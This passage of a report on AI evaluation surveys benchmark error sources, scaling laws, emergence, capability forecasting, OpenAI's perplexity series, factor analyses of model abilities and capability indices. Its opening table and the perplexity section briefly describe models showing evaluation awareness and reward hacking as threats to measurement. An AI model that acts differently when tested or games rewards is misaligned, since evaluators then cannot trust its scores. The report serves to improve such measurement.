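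The table lists the main sources of error, including broken tasks, which audits have found in several benchmarks. "Too low" means that a test understates what it is meant to measure. For a propensity test, this is the model's harmful behaviour.

| Source of error | Direction of bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Harness without needed memory or tools | Too low | Repeat the test with the developer's recommended harness |
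| Small token budget | Too low, especially on long tasks | Raise the budget until the score stops improving |
| One attempt, when an attacker would have many | Too low | Report success by number of attempts |
| Best of many attempts, when an attacker has one or can't recognise success | Too high | Score the first or final answer |
| Refusals counted as failures | Too low for capability | Test without safeguards and report refusals separately |
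| Poor prompting or hidden ability | Too low | Train the model on good examples and test it again |
| Evaluation awareness in a propensity test | Usually too low, sometimes too high | Use realistic scenarios and suppress the model's signs of awareness |
| Evaluation awareness in a capability test | Either | Compare different elicitation methods and read the run records |
| Reward hacking | Too high | Read the run records, close the loophole and repeat the test |
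| Contamination | Too high | Use private tasks or tasks newer than the training data |
| Broken tasks | Either | Have experts review the tasks and answer key |

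## Studies of how capability scales with compute and training

Better test conditions make measurements of an existing model more accurate, but forecasts of future models have to rely on scaling laws. These formulas predict a model's loss well. Predicting a particular ability from loss is much harder, and new training methods have further weakened the link between the two since 2024.

### The loss formula

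Language models begin training with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how bad their predictions are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The average over all tokens in a text is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

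The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α determine how much loss a finite model adds, and B and β how much a finite amount of data adds. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

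The largest model in the study, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about the same computing power as Chinchilla. Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99. Chinchilla, the smaller model, was also better at answering questions, scoring 67.5% on the exam collection MMLU compared with Gopher's 60%. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ noticeably in ability, depending on how their developers divide it between size and data.

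The formula also predicts diminishing returns to compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so making both the model and the data 3.2 times as large takes ten times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, this lowers the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.86, and another tenfold increase in compute lowers it to 1.81. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) presents Epoch AI data showing that the compute used for large training runs has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017.

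In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI disputed the constants in the Chinchilla scaling law. They reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

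The revision hardly changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla itself, which is 1.97 with the new constants, but it matters more for extrapolation. With 100 times the compute, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.81, which is below the lowest loss that the revised formula allows for any model. A scaling law can thus be accurate for models close in scale to those used to fit it and still predict the loss of much larger models poorly.

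### Why loss does not determine ability

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw. If the probability a model gives to the right token in those cases rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only about 0.0002, and a developer watching the loss would see nothing unusual.

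Test scores also depend on things the loss leaves out, such as the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. A model might give the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, and so choose correctly. If a larger model gives them 40% and 45%, it predicts the right answer better but gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a major obstacle to forecasting. To predict the score, a forecaster needs to know how scale changes the probability of each wrong answer, and those probabilities don't follow the loss closely.

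### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. If dangerous abilities emerged in this way, we could not predict them by testing small models.

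Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump usually comes from the scoring rule. Over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

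If an answer requires 20 correct steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of a correct 20-step answer |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A seemingly modest improvement in per-step accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the final score from 12% to 82%. On a graph of final scores, the ability therefore seems to appear suddenly.

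A jump explained this way can still be dangerous, because real attacks may have the same all-or-nothing structure. Someone who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to take over a network may have achieved nothing. In that case, the final score measures the danger better than the smooth one. On AISI's cyber range, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but never took over the network.

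The reply helps evaluators by giving them a reason to score the steps separately, but they have to know what the steps are. Researchers usually find a measure that changes smoothly after the jump has happened, when they know which ability to look at.

Some jumps in performance also seem to remain when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even with scoring rules that give partial credit. This counts against the view that emergence is only an effect of scoring, though the models were small by current standards and later abilities may not behave the same way.

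### Attempts to predict particular scores

OpenAI made one of the few public forecasts of a task score before a major model existed. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted the formula

−mean(log pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is the training compute and a and k are constants. It recorded the forecast before training finished. Taking the logarithm of the pass rate has much the same purpose as scoring steps separately, since it makes a change from 0.1% to 1% as visible as one from 10% to 100%.

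The forecast was accurate for the group of problems that OpenAI presented, and nearly as accurate for most of the others. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest by how well smaller models did on them. The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. GPT-4 also did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and the report describes a task on which models had got worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

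In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing benchmark scores from about 100 public models, which is cheaper than training a series of models. They summarised each model's general ability using principal component analysis, which compresses many correlated scores into a few numbers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those numbers to scores on a new task. Within a family of models trained in the same way, the summary numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

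With this method, Ruan and colleagues could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. A safety team could use such a curve to estimate a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheaper ones. But a future model has no benchmark scores yet, so the team would first have to predict its general ability from compute. That works only if the developer keeps training in the same way.

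Kearns also objects that model size affects benchmark scores so strongly that the main component in Ruan's method mostly measures size rather than ability, and that the method treats benchmark errors as real differences between models. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a set of underlying abilities, which influence the scores with some error. On public leaderboard data, this alternative predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. A team trying to predict a dangerous ability should probably test its method the same way, by hiding a known result and trying to predict it.

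Success on chosen examples is weak evidence of how often such forecasts work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that task performance improved predictably as loss fell in only 39% of cases. In the others, it changed erratically or suddenly, stayed flat, or got worse. Seemingly minor choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss, could change the trend entirely.

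Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy from compute without predicting loss first. When they kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed, a simple power law fitted the results on several popular benchmarks well.

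The two results can be reconciled because Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training and chose established benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues took a wider range of tasks as they found them. Dangerous-capability tests are closer to the second situation, since they are often new, small models tend to fail them completely, and outsiders rarely know how a developer trained the model. The 39% figure comes from small models and ordinary language tasks, so it doesn't estimate how often forecasts of hacking or virology capabilities would succeed, but there is no obvious reason to expect those forecasts to do better.

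### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

All these methods assume that pretraining determines most of what a model can do. That was a reasonable approximation until OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting models also think at length before they reply. A model's ability therefore depends at least on the compute used for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for each answer.

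GPT-5 showed that training compute alone had become a misleading guide to a model's capability. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still much better at mathematics and coding, and GPT-4.5 had disappointed many users.

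Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the reversal. Chips were in short supply, and reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve a model. Continuing the old trend would have taken a training run of about 10^27 operations, which Josh You of Epoch AI estimated would need at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 processors OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Neither reason implies that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

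Scaling up reinforcement learning initially took little extra compute, partly because it started from so little. If it takes up 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, and a second tenfold increase roughly doubles the original total. A third brings the total to about 11 times the original. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, makes this kind of argument to explain why models' time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold a year before. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending.

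The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's time horizon was reportedly doubling every 3.6 months. The argument about cost could still be right, because progress may have come from another source, and OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before. Nobody has published data that would separate the two contributions.

Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying them for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that a model's success rate on problems like those in its training follows an S-shaped curve:

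R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max the ceiling, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and b the steepness of the curve. With a stable training method, they could predict the later part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its early part.

However, the ceiling differed between training methods, so a developer who changes the method has to fit the curve again. The formula also applies only to problems similar to those in training. It doesn't predict whether training on programming contests will make a model better at breaking into networks, which is usually what a safety team needs to know.

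The compute spent running a model is even harder to include in a forecast, because users choose it after training. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Chinchilla could generate 100 million tokens, AISI's limit on its cyber range, with about 1/40,000 of the compute used to train it. An attacker who could never afford to train such a model can easily afford to run one for longer, which greatly affects performance on AISI's tasks. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations counts only training compute, so regulators can use it to identify models that deserve examination, but not to determine what someone with a large token budget could do with them.

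### OpenAI's perplexity series

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to set shared limits on development. Perplexity can be used to measure pretraining without knowing the compute. Pachocki released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models before any post-training) since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training.

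The values below are approximate. The second column is calculated from them and gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (unnamed model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
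| 0.68 to 0.70 (future models) | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that perplexity will remain informative after today's benchmarks are saturated. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He also expects models in the next range to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He proposed no figure or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

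Pretraining loss abruptly began falling faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which showed log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research.

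A forecast depends almost entirely on whether the recent or the earlier rate continues. A developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, but in almost three years at the earlier one. The series includes only 13 models, and fewer still fall in the fast period, which has lasted less than a year.

### Flat perplexity and rising scores

The slow period is the strongest evidence that perplexity alone can't measure capability. GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart, though it came out almost three years later. The trend of 0.022 a year accounts for a fall of only about 0.06 over that time.

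Benchmark scores rose sharply in the same period. GPT-4 scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, where guessing gives 25%. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92.4%. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from OpenAI and the GPT-4 figure from Epoch AI, so the test conditions differed, but no plausible difference in conditions would explain the 56-point gap. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals on office tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals 70.9% of the time, up from 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier.

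Most of this improvement probably came from reinforcement learning and thinking time. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning before an answer greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. A developer who relied on perplexity between 2023 and 2025 would have missed most of the progress in that period, including the arrival of models that can carry out long tasks.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2 doesn't quite fit the flat line. When the model came out, OpenAI's Aidan Clark told Fortune (2025) that the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining. Clark's statement and the flat line could both be right if the pretraining improvements made the model cheaper to train or run without making it much better at prediction, or if they helped with kinds of text other than code.

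### Objections to perplexity as a shared measure

According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. They are right, because a model that predicts text well also predicts the mistakes people make in it. Pachocki concedes more broadly that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies split text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.20 per byte.

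Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested using a measure per byte for this reason. Microsoft could compare one of its models with OpenAI's directly because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data. It reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If perplexity is as important as Pachocki believes, the two base models should have similar potential. Independent tests could check this after both models have had comparable further training.

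OpenAI switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o, which may also have affected its own series. If the company didn't correct for this, newer models may have had slightly harder predictions to make, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would be an artefact of the switch.

Another problem is that perplexity depends on the test data. OpenAI measures it on code, so a model trained on more code can improve its score without getting better at biology or persuasion. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, among other things. OpenAI did not report GPT-2 and GPT-3 on this dataset because predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. A shared limit would need several kinds of text, chosen by someone other than the developers, who have a reason to prefer data that gives their models favorable results.

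The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data is also unknown. If it is 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining avoidable loss, but if it is 0.30, the same reduction removes only 15%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach this minimum, so a reduction of 0.05 would bring different gains at different points on the scale.

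The most serious weakness for safety is that the link between perplexity levels and abilities has been claimed only in hindsight. The mathematical results appeared at about 0.76, but the models also changed in other ways, and a single series of models from one company isn't enough to separate the possible causes. Pachocki's prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. A stronger test would be to state beforehand which tasks a model should manage at a given perplexity, then check them on another company's model.

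Perplexity still has advantages over benchmarks as a warning sign. Developers can measure it during training, and the result doesn't depend on a harness or on whether the model refuses. An unexpectedly large fall would be a good reason to run dangerous-capability tests earlier than planned. But the slow period shows that developers can't justify skipping those tests just because perplexity hasn't fallen. Raschka would also like to see the series plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models improved faster than a scaling law would have predicted or simply used more compute.

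### What a developer can forecast

Pretraining loss is the most predictable quantity, as long as the data and training method stay the same. Developers can also usefully forecast the average score on a familiar type of task if smaller models already succeed some of the time, and they can forecast the progress of a reinforcement learning run once its early part is complete. Each of these forecasts extends a curve that the developer has already begun to observe.

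The timing of a new ability is much less predictable, because there is no trend to extrapolate while every model fails at the task. The effect of a new training method is equally hard to predict. A forecaster in 2023 with a perfect formula for loss would still have underestimated the models of 2025. Persuasion studies found a similar problem on a smaller scale, where two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than a large increase in compute would explain.

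Even a good forecast of a quantity that changes smoothly with scale can leave the danger uncertain. If one failure ends a 100-step attack, a model that succeeds at 96% of steps has a 2% chance of completing it, and one that succeeds at 98% has a 13% chance. Few capability forecasts are precise enough to distinguish between those two success rates.

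## Statistical studies of how capabilities relate

A developer who can't forecast a dangerous ability from compute may still be able to infer it from abilities that are easier to test. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure the strength of this tendency with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. An evaluator can use the results to help judge how well a mathematics or coding score can substitute for a score on hacking or virology. The results are much less useful for predicting what happens when a developer trains a model to improve at only one of these abilities.

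### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of tests and then looks for a few underlying factors that could produce those correlations. The usual model is

x = Λf + ε

where x is the list of one model's test scores, f its shorter list of factor values, Λ a table of loadings, and ε the part of each score that no factor explains, including random error. The analyst first puts all scores and factors on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If there is only one factor, a test's loading is simply its correlation with that factor.

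The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If mathematics has a loading of 0.9 and programming 0.8, the two tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If translation has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.45 with mathematics and 0.40 with programming. In practice the analyst knows only the correlations and has to work out the loadings from them. Here 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, the loading for mathematics.

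Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for mathematics, 64% for programming and 25% for translation. The average, 57%, is the kind of figure studies report for a general factor. With four or more tests, one factor may not fit all the correlations. If the factor predicts a correlation of 0.30 between two tests and the observed correlation is 0.50, the two probably share something else, and the analyst may add a second factor. A common check, parallel analysis, keeps only the factors that explain more variance than factors computed from random data of the same size.

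Principal component analysis, the method behind observational scaling laws, is similar, but it doesn't set aside the variance specific to each test, so its percentages tend to be somewhat higher. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that the analogy with human test-takers is mathematical, so a general factor in models' scores doesn't mean that models think as people do.

### One factor or several

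The first of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad public benchmark. Three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension (33%), language modelling (skill at predicting the next word, 31%) and reasoning (17%). School mathematics problems had a loading of 0.96 on reasoning, and summarising news articles had a loading of 0.91 on comprehension. MMLU, the collection of exam questions, loaded on both.

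The sample had only 29 models, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, but a second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, found the same three factors.

This result is closer to a single general factor than it looks. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, which implies that the first principal component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Analysts usually "rotate" factors so that each task loads mainly on one, and this spreads the shared variance across all three factors. The rotated factors were also correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

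Later studies with more models found one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, many of them near-copies. They removed models with almost identical scores, then models with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found a general factor plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The equivalent figure for people is 40% to 50%.

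Ilić and Gignac got much the same results with looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. But filtering by name misses models that different people built from the same base model and named differently. Several of the 12 tests also come from MMLU and share its format, which probably raises the correlations between them.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten current benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

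The figure varies widely across three other analyses from 2026. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* puts it at 90%, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* at almost 70%, and *CogBattery*, which gave models tasks adapted from human psychology, at 39%.

| Study | Models | Variance explained by the largest factor or component | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% after rotation | 3 |
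| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | about 66% | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 75% | 1 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 90% | – |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | – | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | 39% | 2 |

The figures vary partly because the studies used different numbers of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.56, the first principal component explains 78% of the variance with two tests, 65% with five and 58% with 27. The 90% figure is high partly because it comes from only five benchmarks.

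The choice of tests also matters. When *CogBattery* reduced its measures to 12 main ones, parallel analysis kept one dimension instead of two. Benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding all reward the step-by-step problem solving that developers train for, while psychological tasks cover more varied behaviour. The general factor's percentage share therefore depends as much on the tests as on the models, and it has no single true value.

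None of the three larger analyses measured how strongly hacking, virology or persuasion depends on the general factor. Measuring this would require dangerous-capability test scores from dozens of models, and evaluators usually run the expensive tests on only a few.

### General ability or model size

Large models do better than small ones on almost all tests, so factor analysis would find a general factor even if model size were the only reason their scores were correlated. For example, two tests that each correlate at 0.8 with model size, and are otherwise unrelated, correlate with each other at 0.64.

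Kearns argues that this is largely what has happened. Psychologists could ignore the problem because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. He fitted his own statistical model, in which a language model's size affects its scores through its abilities, to scores on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. It did better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.

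Model size doesn't seem to fully explain the first component, though. In Kearns's data, the component had as much variance as 11.70 average subtasks, and removing the effect of size reduced this by only a fifth, to 9.34. *CogBattery* found a larger effect of size. Its first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, and a similar correction reduced the component's share of the variance from 39% to 27%.

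The correction is also incomplete, because parameter count is only one aspect of scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, because it was trained on much more text. Differences in the amount of training text still affect scores after controlling for size, and their effect can look like a general ability. Developers also rarely publish the size of their leading models, so nobody outside the companies can apply the correction to the models that matter most for safety.

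To guess a model's virology score from its other scores, an evaluator needs only a stable correlation, whatever causes it. The cause matters more to a developer who improves a model's coding through post-training, which leaves its size unchanged. If size produced the correlation, the developer can't assume that virology will improve along with coding.

Burnell and colleagues found signs that training can improve one ability while worsening another. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and predict text worse (−0.50). Only eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned, so these estimates are rough. OpenAI's perplexity series avoids this complication because it uses base models, which have not been instruction-tuned.

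### What the general factor leaves out

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes one way to separate general ability from what is specific to a benchmark, called a bifactor model:

y = λ₁g + λ₂s + ε

Here y is a model's result on one question, g its general ability, s its ability specific to that benchmark, λ₁ and λ₂ the loadings, and ε error. The method assumes that g and s are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* says real capabilities are probably not so neatly separate, but the assumption lets researchers estimate how much information a benchmark adds beyond g.

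Much of the variation in a benchmark's scores can be specific to that benchmark, even when the general factor is strong. If a virology test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, that factor explains 64% of the variance in scores and leaves a spread of 0.6 standard deviations around the predicted score. A model one standard deviation above average in general ability would have an expected virology score 0.8 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from 0.4 below average to 2.0 above it. General ability can therefore give a rough estimate of a new model's virology score, but the estimate is far too imprecise to rule out a dangerous ability.

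Correlations also shrink among the best models, because these differ less in general ability. Suppose the standard deviation of general ability among leading models is a third of what it is among all models, while specific abilities vary as before. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on general ability would correlate at 0.72 across all models, but at only 0.23 among the leading ones. Most safety decisions concern the strongest models, but factor analyses get their statistical power from including many weak ones.

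The studies disagree about the remaining pattern. *CogBattery* still found two dimensions after removing the effect of size. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* used three to predict scores, but predictions were sometimes better with two, or with more than three. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a programming benchmark and a benchmark of hard general knowledge were almost uncorrelated (0.04). However, some correlations in that study come from as few as five models, and with five models the 95% interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.87 to 0.89.

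Vision is a clearer exception to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of one test, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. On another test, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when it also received a text description that contained no new information about the game.

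Models can also be unreliable on tasks that people find easy. On the simpler image version of the box task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41, while 11 people averaged about 0.96. The model's scores also varied widely between three identical runs. A model like this might write good exploits but fail at an attack that requires it to read a screen.

Agents' abilities also vary within a single profession. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on 79% of the company's tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An overall success rate for "AI research" would hide these differences.

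Some benchmarks mix several abilities, which makes it harder to see when a model is strong in one and weak in another. *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, examines each benchmark question to find out which capabilities it measures. Evaluators could use this approach to build shorter tests that concentrate on one ability.

### Capability indices

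A capability index condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, which applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on the benchmark's sharpness, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a sharpness of 0.1, a model with an index of 140 should score 50% on it, and one with an index of 150 should score 73%. On a benchmark with the same sharpness but a difficulty of 160, the second model should score 27%.

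Epoch AI estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. Models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, because models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. Unlike an average of raw scores, an index can therefore track progress for years as individual benchmarks become saturated.

The estimates are uncertain by a few points. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the width of o3's interval equals almost three months of progress. The two models may still differ in capability even though their intervals overlap. Models tested on the same benchmarks share some of the error, so it is better to estimate the difference between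 them directly. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a new version of the index that allows such comparisons and gives better-founded intervals.

Kinniment and colleagues introduced METR's own index, the MCI, in the November 2026 update alongside the new time horizons. The index is part of METR's work on abilities relevant to AI research, so it is more informative about automated research than about biology or persuasion.

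A single index summarizes a model's abilities well only to the extent that they rise together. Suppose one model is as good at hacking as a typical model with an index of 160, but only as good at virology as one with an index of 140, and a second model is the reverse. If the two fields count equally, both models get an index of 150. A threshold based on the index would treat them the same, even though the first needs stronger safeguards against hacking and the second against biological misuse.

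The mix of benchmarks in an index determines what it mostly measures. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The time horizon and the mathematics index cover work that a program can check, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, as Newsroom America notes. Faster growth on these measures is therefore weak evidence that persuasion or laboratory troubleshooting also improved faster.

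Using an index score to estimate practical ability adds another source of error. Naam criticises forecasts that use ECI scores to extend METR's time horizons. He reports that the length of research tasks that models could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than such forecasts implied.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

If most benchmarks reflect a general factor, safety benchmarks may too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated this for dozens of models. It used principal component analysis to compute a general capability score for each model from ordinary benchmarks, then correlated those scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The title is the paper's term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

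Many safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability, including ETHICS, which asks models to make moral judgments, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, was much less closely related to general ability. Burnell and colleagues' earlier data are consistent with these results, since TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, both had loadings of about 1 on the reasoning factor.

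A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities, since people may be safer with a model that makes fewer factual mistakes. But a developer can't attribute a higher score to its safety work if a more capable model would be expected to get that score anyway. If the usual trend predicts a rise of nine points and the score rises by ten, only one point might come from the safety work.

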